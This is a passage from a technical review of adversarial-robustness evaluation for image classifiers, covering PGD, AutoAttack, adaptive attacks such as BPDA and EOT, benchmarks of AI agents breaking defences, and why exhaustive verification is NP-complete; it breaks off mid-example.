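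To put numbers on their example, let $\epsilon = 1$, and let the correct class lead class A by $0.5 - 0.4\delta$ and class B by $0.5 + 0.8\delta$. PGD tries to reduce the margin, which is the smaller of the two leads. If it starts at a positive $\delta$, the lead over A is smaller, so the attack raises $\delta$ to 1, where A is still 0.1 behind. If it starts at a negative $\delta$, the lead over B is smaller, so the attack lowers $\delta$ to $-1$, where B is ahead by 0.3. One random start succeeds half the time, and two starts 75% of the time.

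In the earlier two-input linear model, PGD was certain to find the worst corner because the margin was a single linear function, as it always is for a linear model with two classes. But with three or more classes, the margin is the lowest of several linear functions, and PGD can settle in a corner that is not the worst.

Gowal and colleagues propose a remedy called MultiTargeted, which makes a separate run for each wrong class $t$ to raise $z_t - z_y$. In a linear model this difference is linear, so a run cannot get stuck before it reaches the highest value in the ball. They prove that one run per wrong class always finds the worst point of a linear model if the set of allowed inputs is convex, as a ball is.

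In a test on a million randomly generated linear models with three classes, ordinary PGD with two starts succeeded on 96.16% of the inputs that had an adversarial example. It always succeeded when both wrong classes were within reach, but only 92.39% of the time when just one was. A good classifier has few wrong classes within reach, so ordinary PGD is more likely to miss errors in good models than in poor ones.

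The guarantee does not extend to deep networks, and Gowal and colleagues constructed cases where ordinary PGD does better than MultiTargeted. MultiTargeted lowered the accuracy of the Mądry group's public CIFAR-10 network to 44.03%, the lowest on the group's leaderboard at the time. It lowered the accuracy of the group's MNIST network to 88.36%, but ordinary PGD with carefully tuned settings lowered it to 88.21%.

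AutoAttack aims at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image, using a targeted form of DLR:

$$-\frac{z_y - z_t}{z_{(1)} - \tfrac{1}{2}(z_{(3)} + z_{(4)})}.$$

The denominator uses the average of two scores because the target class may have the third-highest score. In that case, the plain DLR denominator would fix the loss at −1.

The nine targeted runs lowered accuracy more than five untargeted runs did on 35 of 36 models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. On a network by Kim and Wang, accuracy was 48.41% under the untargeted runs and 35.93% under the targeted ones. Some of the difference may come from making nine runs instead of five. On MNIST, the untargeted runs lowered accuracy slightly more on six of nine models.

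### The smallest change that works

PGD looks for the highest loss within a fixed distance. The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB) looks for the shortest distance at which the model errs. For a linear margin with weights $w$, the earlier formula for the worst margin gives this distance directly. The margin $m(0) - \epsilon\|w\|_1$ reaches zero when

$$\epsilon = \frac{m(0)}{\|w\|_1},$$

which is 1/5 = 0.2 for the two-input model. Multiplying the scores by a constant multiplies both the margin and the weights, so the distance does not change.

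A deep network is not linear, so FAB repeats the calculation. Each time, it treats the network as linear around the current point, estimates where the nearest decision boundary is, and moves there with a bias towards the original image. When it finds a misclassified point, it steps back towards the original and looks for a closer one. The attack succeeds at a given $\epsilon$ if the closest misclassified point it has found is within $\epsilon$ of the original, so a single run gives the result for every budget.

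FAB uses the gradients of the scores, which don't vanish when the gradients of the probabilities do. On Atzmon and colleagues' network, robust accuracy was 79.67% under Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss and 40.73% under FAB. To limit computation on datasets with many classes, AutoAttack runs a targeted version of FAB that considers the boundary with one wrong class at a time.

### Search without gradients

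Some networks have gradients that none of these attacks can use. Xiao and colleagues built one in which each layer keeps only its strongest units and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change in the input can change which units a layer keeps, which makes the scores jump. The gradient describes only the smooth piece between jumps, so it gives no information about them. FAB found no adversarial examples for this network, so its accuracy under attack was 79.28%, the same as on clean inputs.

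Square Attack needs only the model's output scores. It picks a random square in the image and shifts each colour channel within it up or down by the full $\epsilon$. The attack keeps the change if it brings the model closer to an error and discards it otherwise, then tries another square. The squares cover most of the image at first and shrink during the search. After 5,000 tries per image, Xiao and colleagues' network had 20.44% accuracy.

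Square Attack doesn't use gradients and is usually weaker than attacks that do. The Mądry group's CIFAR-10 network classified 53.10% of images correctly under Square Attack, compared with 44.28% under Auto-PGD with targeted DLR. On MNIST, however, Square Attack did at least as well as each of the other three attacks on all nine models, including some that their developers had tested heavily with PGD.

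### The four attacks together

AutoAttack runs four attacks: Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss, targeted Auto-PGD, targeted FAB, and Square Attack. The two targeted attacks run once for each of nine target classes, and the other two run once. Each gradient-based run has 100 steps. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

In 2020, Croce and Hein applied the AutoAttack ensemble to 49 published deterministic models. Accuracy fell below the published figure on all but one, by more than 10 percentage points on 13 models and more than 30 on 8. On the exception, by Qin and colleagues, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of a published figure that had taken 180 restarts of a 200-step PGD variant. Croce and Hein also tested six randomized models, three of them at two perturbation budgets each, and every published figure was again too high.

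The table below shows how much each model's measured accuracy depended on the choice of attack. All the networks classify CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of about 8/255, except the last, which classifies MNIST with a budget of 0.3. The columns after the published figure give the accuracy (%) under each attack.

| Network | No attack | Published | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
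|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang et al. | 93.52 | 31.4 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |
| Wang and Zhang | 92.82 | 66.9 | 69.62 | 29.73 | 29.10 | 66.77 | 26.93 |
| Atzmon et al. | 81.30 | 43.17 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 |
| Chan et al. | 93.79 | 15.5 | 2.06 | 0.53 | 58.13 | 71.43 | 0.26 |
| Xiao et al. | 79.28 | 52.4 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |
| Mądry et al. | 87.14 | 47.04 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
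| Mądry et al., MNIST | 98.53 | 89.62 | 90.57 | 90.57 | 93.69 | 88.56 | 88.50 |

The true robust accuracy of Wang and Zhang's network was at most 26.93%, but two very different attacks, Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss and Square Attack, both gave about the published 66.9%. An evaluator who had run only these two would have taken their agreement as confirmation of the published figure.

Each of the four attacks did badly on some network. Auto-PGD with targeted DLR was the most reliable, never more than 12 points behind the best single attack. The largest gaps for the others were 59 points for FAB, 70 for Square Attack and 89 for Auto-PGD with cross-entropy. Combining the attacks also helps when none of them fails outright. On Wang and Zhang's network, FAB was the strongest single attack, but for about 2% of the test images it failed and at least one of the others succeeded.

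For the Mądry group's CIFAR-10 network, by contrast, the ensemble lowered the published robust accuracy by only three percentage points. Croce and Hein found that the most robust models were trained with variants of the group's adversarial training. Many of the models with the largest drops came from papers that claimed to improve on that method.

Even the accuracy measured by combining several attacks can be far too high. AutoAttack left Xiao and colleagues' network with 18.50% accuracy, but when Croce and Hein gave Square Attack 10,000 tries and 10 restarts, accuracy fell to 8.0% on a sample of 500 images. They presented AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack.

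### RobustBench and newer ensembles

RobustBench ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, with one fixed perturbation budget for each distance measure. Where another attack has found more adversarial examples, the leaderboard also lists the lower accuracy. If AutoAttack misses errors in some models but not others, the ranking may be wrong, so researchers have looked for stronger attack ensembles to check it.

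Liu, Peng and Tang (2022), in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, use an algorithm to build an ensemble of attacks. It repeatedly adds the attack and number of steps that break the most additional images per step. They built one ensemble for L-infinity and one for L2, each on a single older CIFAR-10 model, and applied them unchanged to 45 leading models from RobustBench. The new ensembles matched or beat existing ones on all but one model, and on 29 they gave the lowest robust accuracy yet reported.

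The improvements were tiny for the leading CIFAR-10 models under L-infinity. The top model went from 66.58% to 66.53%, and most of the others moved by a tenth of a point or less. Liu and colleagues also prove that, on the model used to build the ensemble, their algorithm achieves at least 63% of the best success rate that any ensemble of the same candidate attacks could reach in the same number of steps. The guarantee does not cover errors that none of the candidates can find.

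In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) built ensembles of minimum-norm attacks, which, like FAB, look for the smallest change that causes an error. For each image, the ensemble keeps the shortest distance that any of its attacks finds. The accuracy at a budget $\epsilon$ is the share of images whose distance is greater than $\epsilon$, so one evaluation gives a curve of accuracy against $\epsilon$ instead of a single figure. Their pool of attacks includes a version of Auto-PGD that shrinks the ball after each success and enlarges it after each failure.

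Scionis and colleagues compared their ensembles with AutoAttack on 30 robust models, most of them from RobustBench, using 1,000 images for each. Under AutoAttack, the most robust CIFAR-10 models kept 67.8% accuracy at 8/255. The best CIFAR-10 model that Croce and Hein tested in 2020 kept 59.53% at the same budget. The most robust ImageNet model in the newer comparison kept 53.9% at 4/255. RobustBench may list higher figures, since the 30 models are only a selection.

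Under L-infinity, the new ensemble used up to 12,000 passes through the network per image but matched or beat AutoAttack on only 13 of the 30 models. Model accuracy under the two attacks never differed by more than 0.9 points. Under L2, the new ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack on 29 models. The largest gap was on an ImageNet model by Rodriguez-Munoz and colleagues, whose accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the new ensemble, so AutoAttack missed adversarial examples for at least 48 of the 1,000 images. The gap was about four points on two other ImageNet models.

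All ten ImageNet models had been trained for L-infinity. The two ensembles agreed to within 0.1 points under L2 on the four CIFAR-10 models trained for L2. In 2019, Croce and colleagues also found that PGD overestimated L2 robustness most in networks trained for L-infinity. A plausible reason is that training for one distance measure removes the harder-to-find errors under that measure but leaves more of them under others. Whatever the cause, an AutoAttack figure deserves less trust when the model was trained for a different distance measure from the one tested.

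Model rankings can also change with the perturbation budget. When Scionis and colleagues varied the L2 budget on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 models moved by at least five places in AutoAttack's ranking. They propose ranking models by the whole curve of robust accuracy against budget, and suggest rejecting a new model early if a fast attack already puts its curve below an established model's. This saves computing time but doesn't prove that the new model is less robust, because the established model's curve is only an upper bound on its robustness. For example, Pang and colleagues' network has 89.48% robust accuracy under Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss, compared with 44.75% for Mądry's, but under the full ensemble Pang's falls to 0% and Mądry's to 44.04%.

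The new ensembles also use only gradient-based attacks, so they cannot faithfully evaluate a defence that masks its gradients, as Scionis and colleagues acknowledge. AutoAttack includes Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, for such cases, but limits it to 5,000 tries per image. With that limit, Xiao and colleagues' network still appeared more than twice as robust as it did under a longer search. An evaluator may have to write a new attack for each defence with unusual gradients.

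## Attacks designed for one particular defence

AutoAttack runs the same four attacks on every model, so a defence can pass it by disrupting what those attacks rely on, by design or by accident, without removing the adversarial examples. To check for this, an evaluator must study how the defence works and design an attack specifically for it, called an adaptive attack. An adaptive attack may do anything the threat model allows.

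### Three kinds of obfuscated gradient

Gradient masking is any property of a model that makes its gradients useless for finding adversarial examples that do exist. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) use the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking caused by the defence's design. They distinguish shattered, stochastic, and vanishing or exploding gradients, and give a way to get around each.

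A shattered gradient is missing or wrong, because part of the defence is not differentiable or causes numerical errors. Many such defences pass the image through a clean-up step $g$ before the classifier $f$. Suppose a model has a single input, $g$ rounds it to the nearest 0.1, and the margin is $10\,(0.58 - g(x))$. At $x = 0.52$, the rounded value is 0.5 and the margin is 0.8. A tiny change to $x$ doesn't change the rounded value, so the gradient is zero and PGD does not move. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, however, the attacker can raise $x$ above 0.55, where it rounds to 0.6 and the margin is −0.2. (A random start would also find this error 35% of the time. With thousands of pixels, a random perturbation rarely pushes enough of them the right way.)

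The remedy is Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attack runs the complete defence to get the true scores, but it computes the gradient as if $g$ were a similar, smooth function. A clean-up step should change an image very little, so the simplest stand-in is the identity function, which gives

$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_v f(v)\,\big|_{v = g(x)}.$$

In the example, this slope is −10, so the attack raises $x$, and one step of 0.04 takes it to 0.56, where the model makes a mistake. Because the gradient is slightly wrong at every step, BPDA often needs more steps than ordinary PGD. Athalye and colleagues found that the attack worked far less well, or not at all, when it left out the clean-up step altogether and used the stand-in for the scores as well as for the gradient.

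Stochastic gradients come from defences that randomly change the image or the network each time they classify. A gradient computed from one random draw may be no guide to the next. The remedy is to attack the average over the draws, a method called Expectation over Transformation (EOT). If $t$ is the random change, the gradient of the average is the average of the gradients:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_t\, f(t(x)) = \mathbb{E}_t\,\nabla_x f(t(x)) \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\nabla_x f(t_i(x)).$$

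The random error in this estimate shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{k}$, and ten draws per step were enough against one defence in the study.

Vanishing and exploding gradients arise when a defence runs a long loop before it classifies, for example to move the image step by step towards more typical ones. The gradient of the whole loop is a product with one factor per step. A hundred factors of 0.9 multiply to about 0.00003, and a hundred factors of 1.1 to about 14,000, so the result is easily too small or too large to use. Here the remedy is a change of variables. Suppose the loop $g$ moves every input into some set of clean images and leaves images already in the set alone. If $h$ is a differentiable function whose outputs all lie in that set, then $g(h(z)) = h(z)$, and therefore

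$$f(g(h(z))) = f(h(z)).$$

The attacker can search over $z$ instead of $x$ and never has to differentiate the loop.

### The nine defences of ICLR 2018

Athalye and colleagues tried these techniques on nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Their developers claimed robustness against an attacker who knows the whole model, but did not prove it. Seven of the defences relied on obfuscated gradients, and the attacks broke six of those completely and one partly.

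| Defence | How it works | Attack technique | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buckman et al. | Encodes each pixel value as a row of zeros and ones | BPDA | 0% |
| Guo et al. | Compresses, crops or rebuilds the image | BPDA and EOT | 0% |
| Ma et al. | Flags inputs by their distances to neighbours inside the network | High-confidence adversarial examples | 5% |
| Dhillon et al. | Randomly switches off units | EOT | 0% |
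| Xie et al. | Randomly resizes and pads the image | EOT | 0% |
| Song et al. | Moves the image towards more probable ones | BPDA | 9% |
| Samangouei et al. | Replaces the image with the closest one a generator can make | BPDA | 55% |
| Mądry et al. | Adversarial training | Standard gradient attacks | 47% |
| Na et al. | A variant of adversarial training | Standard gradient attacks | 15% |

The datasets and budgets differ, so the rows are not a ranking of the defences. Each figure is for the defence alone, although some developers also combined theirs with adversarial training.

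Developers of defences had often considered the attack that later worked and dismissed it. Xie and colleagues, for example, wrote that attacking a larger set of random resizings would be computationally impossible. Their own strongest attack reduced accuracy to 32.8%. Athalye and colleagues reduced it to zero with expectation over transformation (EOT), even though they counted an attack as successful only if the model erred in all ten trials.

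Adding Buckman and colleagues' encoding to adversarial training made the network less robust. The combination seemed to keep 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, but BPDA lowered this to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieves without the encoding. The developers had trained the network against a weak attack, so it never learned to resist a strong one.

The defence that fell only partly was Samangouei and colleagues' Defense-GAN, which uses a generator network $G$ to produce images of digits. Since $G$ only produces images in the clean set, it can serve as $h$. Athalye and colleagues searched for a $z$ that minimizes

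$$\|G(z) - x\|_2^2 + c\,\ell(G(z)),$$

where the first term keeps the result close to the original and the second is small when the classifier errs. The search always succeeded and needed only 1.46 times the distortion that fools an undefended network. This would defeat a perfect Defense-GAN, but the real one looks for the closest image by an approximate search, which altered these adversarial digits enough to spoil them. BPDA then succeeded on 45% of images. The remaining 55% may owe their survival to the inaccuracy of the defence's own search, which is a weak reason to call them robust.

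Athalye and colleagues could not lower the accuracy that Mądry and colleagues had claimed for adversarial training, and they saw no sign of obfuscated gradients. They couldn't invalidate the claims for Na and colleagues' variant either, but those claims were only for about 16% accuracy at half the usual budget, where Mądry's network kept over 70%. Surviving an adaptive attack supports a defence's published accuracy, even when that accuracy is low.

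### Thirteen defences with better evaluations

Almost no developers attacked their own defences adaptively in 2017, but about a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues re-examined thirteen defences from leading conferences and substantially lowered the accuracy of all of them, although most had come with an adaptive evaluation. They needed no new techniques, because the developers' attacks had mostly failed for ordinary reasons such as too few steps, an unsuitable loss, or an older adaptive attack reused without changes.

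One of the thirteen defences was Xiao and colleagues' network, whose gradients don't reflect the jumps in its scores. Tramèr and colleagues plotted the network's margin along a random direction and found that it changed in steps, with jumps even when the image changed by less than 0.1%.

The average loss over a neighbourhood has no jumps. If the attacker adds normally distributed noise to the input, a jump of size $J$ at distance $d$ contributes $J$ times the noise's density at $d$ to the slope of the average, so the attacker can use the slope to find the direction in which the loss increases. Tramèr and colleagues estimated this slope from 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the image at each of 100 steps, or two million evaluations per image. Their attack reduced the accuracy of the adversarially trained version from a claimed 50.0% to 0.16%. An ordinary network of the same size keeps over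 40% accuracy under attack after adversarial training, so the defence had also removed the robustness that this training normally provides.

Their attack on a detector by Roth and colleagues shows a different failure, in which the gradients were sound and the objective was wrong. The detector adds random noise $\eta$ to an input and measures how much the lead of the predicted class $y$ over another class $i$ shrinks on average:

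$$D_i(x) = \big[z_y(x) - z_i(x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_\eta\big[z_y(x+\eta) - z_i(x+\eta)\big].$$

The defence rejects an input if $D_i$ exceeds a threshold for any class. Known attacks produce large values of $D_i$ for opposite reasons. PGD keeps raising the wrong class's score, so the first bracket becomes abnormally large. The Carlini–Wagner attack stops just past the decision boundary, where noise easily changes the predicted class, so the second bracket becomes strongly negative. Roth and colleagues reported that their detector caught 71.4% of attacks on CIFAR-10.

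An adversarial example need not have either peculiarity. Tramèr and colleagues picked an ordinary image $x_t$ from another class, which the detector accepts, and used PGD to minimize $\|z(x') - z(x_t)\|_2^2$ so that the altered image's scores matched those of $x_t$. The altered images always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught 17% of them, or 10% in a version with ten sources of noise that takes more computation. When Tramèr and colleagues also averaged the objective over the noise, the detector caught none. Roth and colleagues had also tried averaging, but they averaged the usual loss, which still rewards abnormal confidence. Tramèr and colleagues expect that matching scores would work less well if the classifier behind the detector were adversarially trained.

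### Warning signs

Some results reveal a failed attack without anyone having to find a better one. Athalye and colleagues list five:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one.
- An attack without access to the weights succeeds more often than one with access.
- Random sampling, with 100,000 points or more, finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- A much larger $\epsilon$ does not raise the success rate.
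- With unlimited distortion, the attack still fails on some images.

A perfect attack could produce none of these. It would find an error whenever the ball contains one, so no other attack could beat it. A larger ball contains the smaller one, so accuracy could never rise as $\epsilon$ grows. With no limit on distortion, the attacker can replace the image with one from another class, so accuracy must reach zero for any classifier that gives more than one answer.

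Accuracy can fall as $\epsilon$ grows even when a defence masks gradients. Verma and Swami, who trained a group of networks to spell out each class as a code word, cited such a fall as evidence against gradient masking, but they also reported nearly 40% accuracy at $\epsilon = 0.5$. That budget can turn every image grey, which limits true robust accuracy to about 10% with ten classes of similar size, so their attack must have missed many adversarial examples. Tramèr and colleagues found that the implementation took logarithms of values it had already squashed between 0 and 1, which ruined the gradients numerically. After they removed those steps, changed the loss and attacked each wrong class from five starts, accuracy at $\epsilon = 0.031$ fell from the reported 57% to under 5%.

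In 2022, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, turned such signs into six measurements that a program can make:

| The indicator triggers when | Likely fault | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The gradient is zero or cannot be computed | Shattered gradient | BPDA |
| The loss changes by 10% or more, on average, at 100 random points within an L2 distance of 0.001 | Stochastic or noisy gradient | EOT |
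| The last point is not adversarial, but an earlier one was | Coding error | Return the best point found |
| The best loss improved by at least 1% of its range in the last ten steps | Attack stopped too early | More steps or another step size |
| The result fools a simplified copy of the model but not the defence | Attack ignores part of the defence | Attack the whole defence |
| An attack with unlimited distortion fails | Search stuck in a flat region | Change the loss |

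Pintor and colleagues found the coding error in the PGD implementations of the four most widely used Python libraries for such attacks. These implementations returned the final point even when an earlier one had succeeded. Fixing the error and adding steps are both mechanical changes. The last two remedies require someone to understand the defence and write a new loss, which Pintor and colleagues say is hard to automate.

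A model can pass all these checks and still have adversarial examples. The 784-pixel version of the hidden-corner network, for example, would trigger none of the checks on either list. Its gradient is never zero, PGD does as well as any one-step attack, and random sampling has practically no chance of finding the error. Its accuracy also falls to zero as the budget grows, because at twice the original $\epsilon$ the gentle slope alone leads to an error. Pintor and colleagues acknowledge this limit and compare their method to software testing, which can remove known bugs but cannot show that none remain.

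### Defences that fell in 2025

The most prominent recent case is diffusion-based purification, which adds noise to an image and then removes it over many steps before classifying the result. The noise is removed by a diffusion model, the kind of network behind most image generators. The defence is random and runs a long loop, so attackers face two of the difficulties from 2018 at once. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of robustness testing, reports that Kassis and colleagues re-evaluated these defences in 2025. Earlier evaluations had computed the gradients through the diffusion steps incorrectly and had purified each image only once. With correct gradients and enough random draws, the claimed robustness collapsed, even for versions that take a majority vote over several purified copies. Another group reached the same result with a separate tool, DiffHammer.

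Adversarially trained networks need checking too, even when the training method has a good record. Talluri also describes 2025 work by Li and colleagues on TRADES, a popular variant of adversarial training that balances accuracy on clean images against stability under attack. With certain batch sizes, learning rates and weightings of the two aims, TRADES produced networks with masked gradients, and ordinary attacks made them look more robust than they were.

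*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reviews the same history and finds that no current defence satisfactorily combines scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness. Adversarial training survives adaptive attacks, but it scales poorly to large models, protects poorly against kinds of change not used in training, and lowers accuracy on clean images.

### Attacks written by AI agents

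If adaptive attacks take expert labour, one way to get more of them is to have AI agents write them. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) built *AutoAdvExBench* to measure how well language models do this. They started from about 612,000 papers, narrowed them down to 211 distinct defences with public code, and managed to run the code for 46. Those 46 gave 51 "real-world" implementations. Another 24 came from a self-study course, whose creators had rewritten published defences to be easy to analyse.

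An agent gets the defence's code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and must return altered versions of the images within the budget. The agent breaks the defence if accuracy on the altered images falls below half the accuracy on the originals. It first runs the defence on an image, then makes the defence differentiable, tries a one-step attack, and extends that to an iterative attack.

In the March 2025 version of the study, the best agent on real-world code used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and broke 11 of the 51 defences. It got 31 running as functions from pixels to scores, made 22 differentiable, and found a working one-step attack on 13. Half of its 40 failures came before it had started on the gradient. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, because the agents kept calling functions that did not exist in it. Other failures were closer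 to the difficulties human evaluators face. One agent replaced a non-differentiable step with a made-up gradient, the sum of the input pixels, which was not zero but gave the attack no useful direction.

The latest published scores are in the conference version, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues' *AutoAdvExBench* (2025):

| Attacker | Course defences broken | Real-world defences broken |
|---|---|---|
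| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Strongest ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |

Opus 4 scored barely higher than the older model on the course defences but more than twice as high on real code. These results date from mid-2025, and agents have improved a lot since, so the table probably understates what current agents can do.

A score of 100% may be impossible, because an adversarially trained network can be robust enough to stay above the threshold. By this criterion, AutoAttack would narrowly fail to break Mądry's CIFAR-10 network, which keeps just over half of its clean accuracy. A model may also succeed by recalling an attack from its training data, since other researchers had already published attacks on some of the defences, although Carlini and colleagues found that giving an agent the relevant attack paper helped little. They also warn that they may have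 simplified a defence or chosen poor settings for it, so breaking it in the benchmark doesn't settle whether the original works.

### Dependence on the evaluator's skill

A common objection to adaptive evaluation is that the result depends as much on the evaluator as on the defence. Two teams may put in different amounts of effort and get different figures, and developers have little incentive to try hard to break their own defences. A leaderboard also needs one procedure for all its entries, which AutoAttack provides. Tramèr and colleagues accept part of this objection, since they maintain that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" and always need tuning to the defence.

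The objection that these attacks depend on skill has little force when an attack succeeds, because anyone can check the result. A fixed procedure also depends on skill, at a level set in advance. Every team that ran the standard attacks on Xiao and colleagues' network would have overestimated its robustness by the same large margin. RobustBench's practice of also listing lower figures from other attacks is a sensible compromise.

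Researchers have also built some of this skill into general tools. Attacking a defence with a detector used to require hand-tuning a compromise between fooling the classifier and evading the detector. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, 2021) found that attacks often used their whole budget on one goal and missed the other. Its version of PGD works on one goal at a time and removes from each step the part that would affect the other. If the classifier's gradient is (3, 1) and the detector's is (0, 1), the attack moves along (3, 0), which to a first approximation leaves the detector's score unchanged. The method reduced accuracy to 0% on four detection defences from major conferences. For one of these, the developers had reported a 2% attack success rate, which the new attack raised to 100% at the same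 budget. AutoAdvExBench suggests that agents can take over more of the work, which weakens the claim that automation is impossible, though the agents still fail on most real defences.

The objection is much stronger when the attack fails. Yin and colleagues built a defence from adversarially trained detectors, one per class, and tested it so carefully that Tramèr and colleagues at first expected it to hold. But the adaptive attack in those tests used a flawed loss. The attack could increase this loss by raising every detector's score equally, which leaves the model's answer unchanged and brings it no closer to an error. An attack whose loss targeted one wrong class at a time lowered accuracy from 55% to 37% for one version of the defence and from 30% to 11% for the other.

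Tramèr and colleagues then explained why their own figures deserve more trust than Yin's. They pointed out that the defence is simple and shows no sign of masked gradients, that their attack is also simple, and that doubling the steps and using ten restarts lowered accuracy by only one more point. These are good reasons to expect that no much stronger attack exists, but similar reasons had made the original evaluation convincing. Tramèr and colleagues acknowledge that without a certificate the evaluation "will ultimately always be empirical".

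## Why the possible attacks cannot be listed and checked

A robustness test would not depend on anyone's skill if it checked every input the attacker may use. For digital images, the number of such inputs is finite. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, 3,072 values in all, and each value is a whole number from 0 to 255. With the customary budget of 8/255, the attacker can move each value up or down by as much as 8. That gives 17 possible levels, or fewer if the value is close to 0 or 255. The ball therefore contains up to

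$$17^{3072} \approx 10^{3780}$$

images. A computer that had checked a billion billion images every second since the Big Bang would have finished fewer than $10^{36}$ of them. PGD with 1,000 steps and 500 restarts visits half a million.

Listing only the adversarial examples that attacks have found, and making the model reject those, also fails, because there can be far too many others close to them. Dimitrov, Singh and colleagues (2022) show this in *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples*. They attack an image many times, draw a box around the adversarial examples they find, and use a verifier to try to prove that the model gives the same wrong answer everywhere in the box. If the proof fails, they shrink the box and try again. On a CIFAR-10 network with 62,000 units, at a budget of 0.008 (about a quarter of the usual one), they obtained a proof for all 36 boxes they tried, and the median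 box contained $10^{573}$ adversarial images.

Even a box of that size is a tiny part of the ball. At a budget of 0.008, each value can take up to five levels, so the ball can hold $5^{3072} \approx 10^{2147}$ images. A box of $10^{573}$ images would contain one in every $10^{1574}$ of them.

The ball contains too many images to check one at a time, but that alone doesn't make it hard to verify a model's robustness. The ball around an input to a linear model contains just as many images, and a single formula gives the worst margin over all of them. The difficulty depends on whether one calculation can cover many images at once.

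### Counting cases instead of images

A ReLU network is linear across all inputs that switch the same units on, so one calculation can cover all of them. The conditions for those on/off states are also linear, so finding the lowest margin over one wrong class is a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently. If we solve one for every combination of on/off pattern and wrong class, the lowest result is the true worst margin.

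With $n$ units there are up to $2^n$ patterns. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) note in *Reluplex* that a simple solver can have to work through all of them, and that this happens in practice as well as in theory. Their test networks, prototypes for a system that keeps unmanned aircraft from colliding, have 300 units each and so up to $2^{300} \approx 2 \times 10^{90}$ patterns. For 62,000 units the count is about $10^{18664}$, far more than the number of images in the ball, so nearly all of those patterns match no image in the ball.

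One reason so few patterns occur is that many units cannot switch on or off within a small ball, and only the units that can switch add cases. A unit in the first layer computes $w\cdot x + b$ before the ReLU. Like the margin of a linear model, this value changes by at most $\epsilon\|w\|_1$ over an L-infinity ball, which is 0.5 for weights 2 and −3 and $\epsilon = 0.1$. If the value at the original input is 0.8, it stays between 0.3 and 1.3, so the unit is always on. If it is −0.2, it ranges from −0.7 to 0.3, so the unit is undecided. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, sort all units this way into always on, always off and undecided, using the bounds for one layer to compute those for the next.

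The size of the region therefore strongly affects how large a network can be checked. In *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), the same group could check the neighbourhood of a single input for networks with several hundred units, but could check whether a network behaved smoothly across a whole region of inputs only for networks with a few dozen. The larger region left more units undecided, and the second check also required two copies of the network.

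Undecided units also restrict one another. With a single input, each first-layer unit switches at one point, so $n$ units divide the line into at most $n+1$ intervals. With $d$ inputs, the number of regions is at most

$$\sum_{k=0}^{d}\binom{n}{k}.$$

For 50 units and five inputs, the sum is about 2.4 million, compared with $2^{50} \approx 10^{15}$ conceivable patterns. But when there are at least as many inputs as units, the sum is exactly $2^n$, so it no longer reduces the number of patterns to check. If each unit depends on a different pixel and switches on when that pixel gets brighter, every pattern occurs somewhere in the ball.

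Dividing the ball by pixel values instead doesn't avoid the problem. Halving the range of each of five inputs gives 32 smaller boxes, but halving each of 3,072 gives about $10^{925}$. Wu, Ozdemir and colleagues (2020), in *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks*, found that splitting the inputs works reasonably well for networks with only a few inputs. With hundreds or thousands, narrowing one input rarely determines whether a unit is on. Splitting on whether a unit is on or off suits these networks better, but Wu and colleagues warn that many splits leave one or both halves about as hard as the original problem, or harder.

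A network can have exponentially many patterns and still be easy to check. In the network where each unit depends on its own pixel, the margin is a sum of separate terms, one per pixel, so we can find the worst point by minimizing each term on its own. This takes 3,072 small calculations, even though there are $2^{3072}$ patterns. Showing that no shortcut exists for networks in general requires a different kind of argument.

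### Hiding a logic puzzle in a network

Computer scientists call an algorithm efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that efficient algorithms can solve. The class NP contains those for which every "yes" answer has a short proof that an efficient algorithm can check. A problem in NP is NP-complete if an efficient algorithm for it would give one for every other problem in NP. Nobody has found an efficient algorithm for any NP-complete problem, and most researchers believe none exists. This conjecture is written P ≠ NP.

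Katz and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any input to a ReLU network satisfies a given set of linear conditions on the network's inputs and outputs. Deciding whether an L-infinity ball contains an adversarial example is a problem of this kind, because the ball limits each input coordinate to a range and the output condition is that some wrong class scores higher than the correct one.

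The problem is in NP because the input itself is the evidence. The harder half of the proof shows that the problem is at least as hard as 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT formula consists of clauses, each of which joins three variables or their negations with "or". The task is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. Take the formula

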